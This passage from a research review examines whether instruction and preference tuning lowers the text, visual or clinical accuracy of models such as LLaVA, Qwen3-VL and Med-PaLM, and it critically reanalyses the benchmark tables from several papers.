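| GSM8K (maths problems) | 39.5 | 6.7 | 20.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Mistral lost accuracy on seven of the eight tasks. Vicuna lost almost no accuracy except on GSM8K, and gained slightly on most of the other tasks. All three VLMs got worse at GSM8K and better at CommonsenseQA. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so a 3-point gain is a net 15 questions.

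*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA did consistently worse than Vicuna on text-only questions from MMLU and ARC, where Ratzlaff and colleagues found small gains for the same model family. Without an image, the language model should do the same computation inside the VLM as outside it. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the prompts, the scoring or the exact model versions, and the small gains for Vicuna are uncertain.

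None of the eight tasks tests conversation, but LLaVA's score also fell on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark. Li, Lin and Pei point out in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* that datasets for visual question answering (VQA) are less varied and complex than the text instructions used to train the original model.

To find out why CommonsenseQA scores rose, Ratzlaff and colleagues sorted by hand 20 questions per model, 60 in all, that the VLM got right and the original got wrong. For 60% of these questions, a picture could have shown the relevant knowledge. The largest such group, a third of the sample, was about where things happen, for example where cars usually travel very fast. The other 40%, such as a question about what leads someone to commit murder, had no clear link to anything visible.

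The models could plausibly have learned some common sense from pictures, but this sample isn't enough to confirm it. CommonsenseQA has many questions about places and objects, so a random sample might also come out near 60%. Sorting the questions that went from right to wrong would have given a comparison. Practice at answering questions is another possible explanation, because LLaVA-1.5's training data includes academic question-answering datasets. Training a copy of the model on the same text without the pictures would help separate the two explanations.

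Mistral started ahead of Vicuna on all eight tasks, and Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that stronger language models lose more. Two model families are far too few to establish this. Mistral and Vicuna also differ in their design, pretraining data and earlier tuning, any of which could explain the result. The claim also depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the original score. On GSM8K, Mistral lost twice as many points as Vicuna, but all three VLMs lost about a sixth of the original score. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral still beat both Vicuna-based models on seven of the eight tasks, so its larger loss is no reason to choose Vicuna instead. Mixing some of Mistral's original weights back in recovered most of the loss.

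### Gains in truthfulness and ethics

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sight Beyond Text*, reported what looks like the opposite effect, in which some language models became more truthful and better at moral judgements after LLaVA's training. They trained several models, using 80,000 examples in the second stage, and tested the language part alone. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models when the researchers updated all the language model's weights. The TruthfulQA scores come from a multiple-choice version of the test.

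| Starting model | Instruction-tuned already? | Ethics, before → after | TruthfulQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | No | 50.4 → 59.1 | 34.1 → 35.8 |
| Vicuna | Yes | 66.6 → 60.4 | 47.0 → 35.8 |
| LLaMA2 | No | 45.8 → 65.4 | 38.9 → 40.2 |
| LLaMA2-chat | Yes | 58.5 → 65.2 | 44.6 → 41.0 |

The base models benefited most. Vicuna scored lower on both tests, and LLaMA2-chat scored higher on ethics but lower on truthfulness. LLaMA2 started at 45.8% on Ethics, which consists mostly of two-way choices, so it did no better than guessing. Some of its 20-point gain may come just from learning to answer the question.

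Tu and colleagues also tested LLaMA2 models trained on the same instructions without the pictures, a comparison missing for CommonsenseQA. On these two benchmarks, the text-only models got most of the same improvement, and including the pictures added about 2.5 points on average. So the gains came mostly from ordinary instruction tuning on text, which Vicuna had already had but a base model had not.

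The same training caused large losses elsewhere. LLaMA's MMLU score fell from 36.8% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 75.1% to 47.5%. A score below 50% on yes-or-no questions suggests a problem with how the model answers as well as its reading. Vicuna's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, also fell, from 10.0% to 5.4%.

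These losses nearly vanished with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The average fall across five benchmarks was 0.17 points. With LoRA, LLaMA2's ethics score hardly moved, but its TruthfulQA score rose by 7.1 points, more than with full training. However, the models also learned less about images with LoRA. LLaMA2 scored 52.0 on a photo-captioning test, against 65.1 with full training. A small loss on text tasks is therefore a good result only if the VLM has also learned to handle images.

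### Does the loss persist in newer models?

The tax persists in more recent VLMs, but it is narrower. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, extracted the language part of six such models and compared each with a text-only model from the same family. The table gives the tax in points.

| VLM | Text-only model | MMLU | BoolQ | IFEval | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
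| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | −6.0 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | −3.0 | −7.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.1 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 14.3 | 9.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.0 | −4.5 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 2.3 | −0.1 | 7.9 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 42.7 | 10.6 |

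The VLMs kept their knowledge, as measured by MMLU, and their reading comprehension, as measured by BoolQ, but lost accuracy where they had to follow exact rules or write out a solution. IFEval tests instructions that software can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. One model that had to write "My answer is maybe" wrote only "My answer". On GSM8K and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the models reasoned in writing and software then looked for the final answer, so some of the loss on those two tests may come from how the models presented their answers. For Molmo2-O on GPQA, Choi and colleagues' main results give a loss of 19.7 points, measured against the published score for Olmo-3. The table measures the loss against their own run of Olmo-3 and gives only 10.6 points, which shows how much matched testing matters.

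Choi and colleagues also counted the IFEval prompts on which each model and its text-only sibling had different results, so we can check whether the losses could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-VL failed 91 of the 541 prompts that its sibling passed, and passed 39 that the sibling failed. That gives a tax of 9.6 points with a standard error of 2.1, so the loss is real. InternVL3.5 lost 43 prompts and gained 33, for a tax of 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

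Training on images seems to reduce text ability more than extra training alone does. Choi and colleagues tested another descendant of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. It lost nothing on IFEval and gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3 points on GSM8K. The two models didn't receive the same amount of training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Text training can lower scores too, as in a smaller experiment where a 3-billion-parameter model lost about 5 points on IFEval.

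These results also count against the idea that stronger models lose more. Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3 passed similar shares of the IFEval prompts before visual training (83% and 82%), but Qwen3-8B's VLMs lost the least and Olmo-3's VLM lost the most.

In nearly all recent comparisons, the text-only model may not be the one the VLM was trained from, but another model trained from the same base. InternVL3 starts from Qwen2.5 base models, which have had no chat tuning. Its low IFEval score may mean that it never learned to follow instructions as well as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did, rather than that visual training erased the ability. *InternVL3* (2025) reports that the InternVL3 models have substantially better language abilities than the Qwen2.5 chat models, partly because text made up about 25% of the training data. Choi and colleagues' results agree with that for MMLU but not for instruction following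 or maths.

### Which sibling to compare with

The result can reverse depending on which text-only model the VLM is compared with. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared their VLMs with the original text-only Qwen3 models and with updated versions labelled "2507". The table counts the language benchmarks on which each VLM scored higher than, equal to or lower than the text-only model. It covers the "instruct" versions, which answer without reasoning at length first.

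| VLM | Against original Qwen3: higher / equal / lower | Against the 2507 update: higher / equal / lower |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 14 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 16 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 1 / 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | not reported | 5 / 0 / 12 |

On problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition, the 4-billion-parameter VLM scored 46.6%, the original text-only model 19.1%, and the updated text-only model 47.4%. Since the text-only update produced about the same gain, better training after the pretraining stage is a much simpler explanation for the VLM's improvement than visual training.

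Bai and colleagues write that their largest VLM beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. Their results don't support this if the counterpart is the 2507 model, the only text-only Qwen3 they tested at that size. The losses are mostly small, from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The reasoning version of the VLM scored lower than the text-only 2507 reasoning model on 19 of 22 benchmarks. The 2507 models were trained differently, so these differences don't isolate the effect of images either. But a developer choosing a model for text alone would usually do slightly better with the text-only one.

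Bai and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B scores 22.6 points higher than Qwen3-8B on GPQA, while Choi and colleagues report that it scores 1.9 points lower. Qwen3-8B can answer directly or reason at length first. Bai and colleagues give its GPQA score as 39.3% without reasoning and 62.0% with it, compared with 61.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B. If Choi and colleagues left Qwen3-8B's reasoning on, that would explain most of the disagreement.

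Other Qwen models show small losses too. Qwen3-Omni, which also handles audio and video, scored 86.6% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, while its updated text-only counterpart scored 89.3%. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the two as on a par. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports that its models that turn text into vectors for search perform slightly worse on text than text-only models of similar size.

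Training on images doesn't have to reduce text ability if the images are part of pretraining. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched models pretrained with and without visual content and found nearly the same average over 15 text benchmarks. The models trained with visual content did somewhat better at coding and common sense. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely changed how well models predicted text. Both experiments kept the amount of text the same, which people adapting a finished language model often don't do. They also provide little evidence about instruction following, where the recent VLMs lost the most.

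### Classifying images

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, compared ten VLMs with two CLIP-type models. The VLMs included LLaVA, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers asked each VLM what was in a picture, with or without a list of possible classes, and marked the reply correct if it contained the right class name.

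Every VLM did worse than the better CLIP-type model on all four datasets. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, GPT-4 Turbo got 60.6% with the list, while the better CLIP-type model got 79.2%. The clearest comparison is between LLaVA-1.5-7B and its encoder, CLIP-L. The table gives accuracy in percent. The classes are types of flower, models of car and, for Caltech101, mostly everyday objects.

| Method | ImageNet | Flowers102 | StanfordCars | Caltech101 |
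|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA writes a name, without a list | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA writes a name, with a list | list too long | 10.2 | 0.0 | 62.1 |
| Most probable name under LLaVA, adjusted | 47.6 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 85.6 |
| CLIP-L, no further training | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 95.8 |
| Linear classifier on LLaVA's last layer | 77.1 | 96.2 | 82.8 | 97.3 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP-L | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 | 97.6 |
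| LLaVA after training its connector on the dataset | 85.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 | 97.5 |

Part of the gap comes from scoring. LLaVA got 0% on cars when it had to write the full name, which includes the make, model and year. It got 48.8% when the researchers instead calculated the probability of every name on the list and took the highest, after adjusting for names LLaVA favours regardless of the picture. It was still 29 points behind CLIP-L. Shorter lists also helped. On ImageNet, the gap was 46 points with 100 candidate classes and 6 points with two.

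Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the language model was losing the visual information. They froze LLaVA and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the vectors in its last layer, a method called probing. The probe reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for a linear classifier trained on CLIP-L. This comparison is fair because both classifiers learned from ImageNet labels. Some information is therefore lost or becomes harder to read, but LLaVA has far more of it than its written answers show.

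LLaVA lacked training in connecting pictures with names. It classified 82.7% of pictures correctly for ImageNet classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% for classes that appeared fewer than ten times. CLIP-L's accuracy was unrelated to how often a class appeared in LLaVA's data. Training LLaVA on the classification datasets closed the gap almost completely, even when the researchers updated only the connector. Training on captions that contained the class name worked nearly as well as training on plain labels, reaching 92.0% accuracy on flowers and 85.4% on cars.

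Better classification also helped LLaVA answer harder questions. Zhang and colleagues built ImageWikiQA, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions that require recognizing an object and knowing something about it, such as where a guinea pig comes from. When they trained LLaVA on ImageNet together with its original instruction data, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 22.8% to 84.4% and its ImageWikiQA score from 38.0% to 49.8%. The original LLaVA scored 55.9% when told what the object was, so the added data achieved about two thirds of the gain available from better recognition. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the ImageWikiQA score to 30.6%, a case of catastrophic forgetting.

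The size of the gap in current VLMs is unclear. Bai and colleagues report 84.6% on ImageNet for the image encoder they trained for Qwen3-VL, but their benchmark tables for the finished VLMs don't include ImageNet. They also kept updating the encoder during multimodal training, whereas LLaVA's stayed frozen. If the encoder was updated, the classification test should include both the original encoder and the one from the finished VLM, because multimodal training may have made the encoder better or worse.

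## Weighing short answers against conversational ones in vision-language models

Most datasets for visual question answering give each question an answer of a word or two, such as "red" for the colour of a bus. A VLM trained on many of these answers tends to score well, because benchmarks also compare its replies with short answers. But it may also give a one-word answer to someone who wanted a description. Conversational training data, like the answers GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA, makes a model more pleasant to use but gives it less practice with fine visual detail.

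### A benchmark leader that users disliked

InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, was trained on 1.6 million examples, most of them with short answers, and led a wide range of benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues reported in July 2023 that it ranked second to last in the Multi-Modality Arena, a platform where users rate VLMs. The last-place model, Multimodal-GPT, had also been trained on raw dataset answers. Chen and colleagues therefore describe an alignment tax on usability, whereas the term usually refers to a loss of accuracy.

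They tried to fix the curtness by rewriting the dataset answers. This required examples of curt answers paired with polite ones, which they made by working backwards. They took conversational answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4 and made them worse in three ways:

- A language model shortened the answer, and half the time it also followed an extra instruction, such as to remove punctuation or use the wrong tenses.
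- A program inserted, swapped or deleted letters, words or sentences at random.
- For long image descriptions, the researchers substituted the captions and object coordinates that GPT-4 had worked from.

They then trained a VLM, OpenFlamingo-9B, on 255,000 examples to recover the good answer from the image, the question and the spoiled answer. The resulting rewriter, Polite Flamingo, produced 1.17 million conversational answers from 37 datasets.

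The rewriter sometimes replaced a correct answer with its own misreading of the picture. Chen and colleagues dropped rewrites that were too short, too long or unchanged. For question answering, they used a model that detects contradictions to reject rewrites that conflicted with the original answer. For captions, they required the old and new text to have a similarity of at least 0.40. They also cut paragraphs that matched the image poorly, because the rewriter often invented objects in its second paragraph. About 970,000 examples remained.

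Clever Flamingo is another copy of OpenFlamingo-9B, trained on these examples and other conversational data. Otter is a VLM also built on OpenFlamingo-9B. The table gives Clever Flamingo's accuracy in percent on three VQA tests.

| Model | OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | VSR (spatial relations) | Grid-3D (directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 52.2 | 48.9 | 27.5 |
| Clever Flamingo | 43.3 | 43.6 | 29.0 |
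| LLaVA-13B | 30.9 | 34.1 | 22.5 |
| Otter | 28.7 | 28.7 | 13.5 |

Chen and colleagues also had a reward model compare replies to 52,000 questions. Clever Flamingo won more than half its comparisons with InstructBLIP and Otter, but lost to LLaVA. So LLaVA gave the most pleasant answers, InstructBLIP gave the most accurate ones on two of the three tests, and Clever Flamingo was in between on both measures. But InstructBLIP has an image encoder three times as large and was pretrained on far more images, so its lead in accuracy isn't only due to short answers.

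A better test of the tradeoff is to compare Clever Flamingo with a version that Chen and colleagues trained on the raw answers instead of the rewritten ones. The raw-answer version was slightly more accurate, even on datasets it hadn't trained on, but much less polite. Rewriting therefore made the model much more usable but slightly less accurate, possibly because some rewriting errors got past the filters.

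Both measurements are rough. The reward model agreed with human annotators on 70% of the pairs where they had a preference. The annotators were told to assume that every reply was correct, so the reward model's score measures only manner, and a polite reply naming the wrong object could still rank first. The accuracy measure is fairer to long replies than exact matching, because a language model checked whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer.

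### Stating the answer format in the prompt

A simpler approach is to tell the model which kind of answer each question needs. InstructBLIP tried this by adding phrases that asked for a short answer. Chen and colleagues argue that it failed because nearly all the training answers were short, so the model could ignore the phrase.

LLaVA-1.5's developers got the model to give both short and conversational answers by ending each short-answer training question with a sentence asking for a single word or phrase. They left the conversational questions unchanged, so the model could learn to answer briefly only when that sentence was present. Anyone testing such a model should include the sentence on short-answer benchmarks and leave it out when testing conversation.

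LLaVA-1.5's training data also included 158,000 conversational examples about images, roughly a quarter of the visual instructions, according to Jing, Fei and Lu (2025) in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*. When they removed these examples and trained for the same number of steps, VQA scores held steady or rose, but the score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images that GPT-4 marks, fell from 63.4 to 50.0. The format sentence lets one model give both short and conversational answers, but the model still has to learn conversation from examples.

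Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, found a much larger effect when they added other datasets to the original LLaVA-7B's conversational data. MMBench is a multiple-choice test about images. POPE uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture to detect hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't there.

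| Added training data | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
| 83,000 yes-or-no questions | 42.9 | 82.0 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 multiple-choice questions | 48.5 | 79.8 | 34.7 |
| 23,000 captions tied to image regions | 37.8 | 77.6 | 46.6 |
| All three | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 |

The yes-or-no data helped most on the yes-or-no test, and the multiple-choice data helped most on the multiple-choice test, so part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from practice with the format. A developer who looked only at MMBench and POPE would have approved the yes-or-no data and missed a 50-point fall in open-ended answers.

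The last row is surprising because each dataset alone sharply lowered the LLaVA-Bench score, but the three together slightly raised it. Perhaps a model trained on only one kind of short answer uses it everywhere, while training on several kinds teaches it to choose based on the question. The researchers didn't test this, and they report only one score per mixture.

### Li and colleagues' repair of LLaVA-1.5

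LLaVA-1.5 still got worse at text conversation. Li and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version scored 5.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.57 for Vicuna. They tried to repair this with about 5,000 questions about images. LLaVA-1.5 wrote four answers to each, and Google's Gemini Pro rated every answer from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They compared four ways of training on this material:

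- Standard SFT used answers that LLaVA-1.5 had not written. The paper is inconsistent about whether Gemini wrote them or they came from the original datasets.
- SteerLM trained the model on its own answers, with the ratings stated in the prompt.
- Rejection sampling was SFT on whichever of the model's own answers had the highest rating.
- DPO used pairs in which the best answer beat another by at least two points.

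The first two tests in the results table have fixed answers, the next two have open-ended questions about images, and the last two involve text conversation. GPT-4 scores all the open-ended tests.

| Model (13B) | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 | – | – | – | – | 81.4 | 6.57 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.4 | 85.9 | 73.1 | 36.3 | 79.3 | 5.99 |
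| LLaVA-RLHF | 60.1 | 86.9 | 76.8 | 37.2 | 81.0 | 6.18 |
| Standard SFT | 65.4 | 85.0 | 63.7 | 36.5 | 50.2 | 5.01 |
| SteerLM | 65.1 | 87.8 | 67.0 | 35.2 | 68.8 | 5.70 |
| Rejection sampling | 67.6 | 88.3 | 70.6 | 38.0 | 74.9 | 6.22 |
| DPO | 66.8 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 6.73 |

DPO improved LLaVA-1.5 on five of the six tests. After DPO, the model scored higher than Vicuna on both text tests, although all the training questions were about images. Its MMBench score fell by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

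Standard SFT lowered five of the six scores. Rejection sampling, which is also supervised training and used the same settings, raised four and lowered two. The main difference is who wrote the answers, which seems to matter a great deal. DPO's lead over both is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues searched for good DPO settings but used LLaVA-1.5's standard settings for the supervised methods, with a learning rate eight times as high as DPO's.

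Li and colleagues chose their DPO settings by trying eight combinations on 1,000 examples and keeping the one with the best LLaVA-Bench score. The scores ranged from 59.1 to 77.4. The final LLaVA-Bench score of 79.1 is probably slightly too high, because they chose the settings using the same tasks, and there are only 60 of them. The gains on MM-Vet and the two text tests are better evidence, because they did not use those tests to choose the settings.

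Another problem is that a model judged the answers. Li and colleagues used Gemini for the ratings so that GPT-4 wouldn't be rating answers from models trained on its own preferences. But when they compared Gemini's ratings with human choices on 500 pairs of answers, the correlations were below 0.1. They attribute this to the subjectivity of the human choices. Gemini may instead give high ratings for qualities people don't care much about, and we can't tell from the 500 pairs which explanation is right. Sun, Shen and colleagues add that model judges may favour long answers, which tend to contain more hallucinations in VLMs. Comparing answers of similar length would show how much of the gain comes from this preference.

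Li and colleagues ran each benchmark only once. To check their ratings, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs and trained again. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.73 to 6.35 with a quarter of the pairs swapped, 6.26 with half and 5.99 with three quarters. They take this as proof that the ratings are good. But swapping half the pairs at random leaves no information in the labels about which answer is better, and more than a third of the model's gain over LLaVA-1.5 still remained. Either single MT-Bench scores vary by a few tenths of a point, or some of the gain has nothing to do with the preferences.

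The improvement is still probably real, though its exact size is much less certain. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, trained on the larger model's preference pairs, improved from 5.87 to 6.23 on MT-Bench and from 30.5 to 39.8 on MM-Vet.

### LLaVA-RLHF did not lose seven points

Li and colleagues contrast DPO's small loss on MMBench with LLaVA-RLHF's "notable drop" from 67.4 to 60.1, while its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 73.1 to 76.8. This looks like a textbook alignment tax, but nobody made LLaVA-RLHF from LLaVA-1.5. Sun, Shen and colleagues, who built it, started from their own supervised model, which had seen about 220,000 examples compared with roughly 630,000 for LLaVA-1.5. The right comparison is with that supervised model:

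| Size | Stage | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Before preference tuning | 52.1 | 86.3 |
| 7B | After | 51.4 | 94.1 |
| 13B | Before preference tuning | 57.5 | 85.2 |
| 13B | After | 60.1 | 95.6 |

The 13B model gained 2.6 points on MMBench, and the 7B model lost 0.7. The 7.3-point "drop" is the difference between two models with different training. The LLaVA-Bench scores in the two papers aren't comparable either, since the same 13B model gets 95.6 in one and 76.8 in the other.

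The effect of preference tuning on accuracy seems to depend on how it is done. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of replies and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, using helpfulness only to break ties. The reward model trained on their choices was poor at spotting invented details, so the researchers gave it captions or other facts about each picture. They also penalized long replies and wrong answers to questions with a fixed answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the 7B model's MMBench score from 52.1 to 48.9, while the version with added facts lowered it only to 51.4. On POPE, however, ordinary reinforcement learning left the score at 82.7, and the version with added facts lowered it to 81.5.

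### Answers in the model's own style

Jing and colleagues offer a reason why training on answers the model didn't write does harm. If an answer is worded differently from what the language model would write, training changes the model's writing style without teaching it anything about the picture. They therefore had Vicuna rewrite LLaVA-1.5's conversational training answers in its own style without changing the meaning. For example, "The wine glass is half full" became "The wine glass is partially filled." Vicuna reviewed its rewrites and rejected fewer than 1% of them. The researchers left the short answers unchanged.

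The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on different versions of the conversational answers. Perplexity measures how unexpected the text is to the language model, so a lower number means a more familiar style. GQA and TextVQA are short-answer tests.

| Training answers | Perplexity | GQA | TextVQA | MMBench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.413 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
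| Vicuna, in "plain English" | 3.465 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Vicuna, no instruction about style | 3.395 | 62.4 | 57.9 | 66.4 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna, in its own style | 3.298 | 62.9 | 58.8 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen-7B, in Qwen's style | not reported | 62.4 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 63.8 |

Qwen's rewrites, in the last row, made almost no difference, though they should have helped too if rewriting worked by making the answers better. The reverse swap, Vicuna's rewrites for a VLM built on Qwen, lowered its GQA score from 63.0 to 61.8.

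The size of the gains is uncertain. Three slightly different rewriting prompts gave scores of 71.3, 68.7 and 68.7 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. All three were higher than the 66.8 for the original data, but changing the prompt's wording shifted the score by more than two points. Gains were smaller for the 13B model, which did slightly worse on MMBench. There is also little sign that the method restored text conversation, since the 7B model's MT-Bench score rose only from 5.98 to 6.04.

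The experiments date from 2023 and use old models, but they are evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and usability, because one change to the conversational data improved both in the 7B model.

### Preference tuning in later models

*M2-omni* (2025) reports that its multimodal model's replies were often too brief and badly formatted after instruction tuning. The developers added a preference stage that combined the DPO loss with 0.3 times the instruction-tuning loss. They updated only 5% of the language model's weights, to limit forgetting.

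Other work from 2025 reports better usability with no loss of accuracy. *OmniAlign-V*, by Zhao, Ding and colleagues, describes 200,000 training examples with complex questions and varied answer formats. Both SFT and DPO on this data improved agreement with human preferences, while scores on standard VQA tests held steady or rose. *MM-RLHF* reports consistent gains across 27 benchmarks from 120,000 preference examples.

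*Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from running DPO on the same model, Qwen2-VL-7B, with five existing preference datasets and a new one, IPA. MMMU and MMStar test knowledge and reasoning about images.

| Preference data | MMMU | MMStar | POPE | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
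| None | 53.8 | 60.7 | 86.2 | 63.1 | 76.6 |
| RLHF-V | 52.9 | 61.0 | 86.4 | 60.4 | 76.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 53.8 | 61.1 | 86.5 | 58.2 | 78.8 |
| VLFeedback | 53.7 | 60.7 | 84.7 | 60.6 | 81.4 |
| Topic-Overwrite | 53.6 | 60.9 | 86.4 | 60.0 | 78.9 |
| MMPR | 54.3 | 58.5 | 86.4 | 61.7 | 83.5 |
| IPA | 54.6 | 61.7 | 87.2 | 64.2 | 84.0 |

Training on the five existing datasets mostly changed fixed-answer scores by no more than a point. The clearest losses were on MM-Vet, an open-ended test, so scores on conversational tests don't always rise and fall together. All five losses are measured from the same starting score of 63.1, though, and if that score was high by chance, every dataset would look harmful. Starting from the 62.0 that Qwen2-VL's developers reported would nearly eliminate the smallest loss but not the largest.

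IPA raised all the scores, perhaps because of how the researchers chose the preferred answers. A model compared each candidate with a reference answer and accepted only those that implied the reference, left out no critical detail, contradicted nothing and followed the instruction. The preferences therefore depended partly on correctness, and style counted for less.

Data that suits one model can harm another. On the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLFeedback raised the MM-Vet score from 29.2 to 32.8 but cut POPE from 84.8 to 74.8. IPA also made this model worse until the researchers removed all answers longer than 150 words. They suspect that the model's low-resolution image encoder misses details that the long answers describe, in which case training on those answers would teach the model to describe things it can't detect.

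## Checking a clinical text model

In the best-known comparison, instruction tuning raised medical exam scores. These exams have fixed answers and depend heavily on knowledge from pretraining, so a general loss of accuracy from tuning should show up there. The reported losses come from other clinical tasks, such as answering requests about long patient records and recognizing uncommon categories.

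### Exam questions and questions from patients

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, compared Google's base model PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning on a broad mix of tasks. They tested both at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, with worked examples in every prompt. Flan-PaLM scored higher at every size on three tests: MedQA (US licensing exam questions), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts). The gains were largest on PubMedQA, where the smallest model improved by more than 30 points. The only permitted answers on PubMedQA are "yes", "no" and "maybe", so some of that gain may come from learning to give one of them.

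The largest Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% on MedQA, 57.6% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on PubMedQA, all records at the time. More than 7 points of the MedQA score came not from tuning but from having the model write out its reasoning 11 times and taking the most common answer.

Singhal and colleagues then tested long answers to 140 health questions of the kind the public asks. One panel of clinicians wrote reference answers, and a different panel of nine rated all the answers without knowing their source. Only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and almost half left out something important.

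To fix this, the researchers used instruction prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and uses a few example answers to train a short series of vectors placed before the prompt. They called the result Med-PaLM.

| Share of answers that... (%) | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| show correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3 | 95.4 | 97.8 |
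| leave out important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| contain incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| are helpful, according to laypeople | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

Flan-PaLM's low ratings are not evidence of an alignment tax, because the clinicians never rated answers from PaLM, the base model, which might have done worse. The ratings show that a model with record exam scores can still give patients bad answers.

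Incorrect content is the one measure on which Med-PaLM did worse than Flan-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Med-PaLM writes longer answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes. The increase in answers with incorrect content is about four out of 140, which could easily be chance. A single clinician rated each answer, which adds noise. The researchers had also not finished measuring how the last step affected exam accuracy, so it may have lowered accuracy slightly.

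Smaller open models also became more usable without losing much exam accuracy. In *AlpaCare*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) started from 167 varied, clinician-written medical tasks. They used GPT-4 to generate about 52,000 more and ChatGPT to answer them, then tuned LLaMA models on the result. The closest comparison is with Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned with the same settings on 52,000 general instructions. The table also includes PMC-LLaMA, which other developers trained on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 textbooks, then tuned on benchmark questions and dialogues.

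| Test | Alpaca | AlpaCare | PMC-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions (win rate, %) | 24.4 | 53.6 | 5.5 |
| MedQA (% correct) | 35.7 | 35.5 | 34.2 |
| MedMCQA (% correct) | 29.2 | 33.5 | 26.1 |
| PubMedQA (% correct) | 75.4 | 74.8 | 68.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (% correct) | 40.8 | 45.6 | 23.6 |

The win rate is the average score against answers from four commercial models, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. AlpaCare's win rate was more than double Alpaca's, but their MedQA scores were practically the same. Human raters also preferred AlpaCare to the best of the other models, by 12 points on correctness and 49 on helpfulness.

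The win rates probably exaggerate the gain, since GPT-3.5-turbo both wrote AlpaCare's training answers and judged the comparisons. Alpaca learned from an older model, text-davinci-003, so part of AlpaCare's lead may come from a better teacher model rather than from medical content. The comparisons show that varied medical instructions work better than general ones, but they leave out the untuned LLaMA, so they can't show whether tuning itself reduced accuracy.

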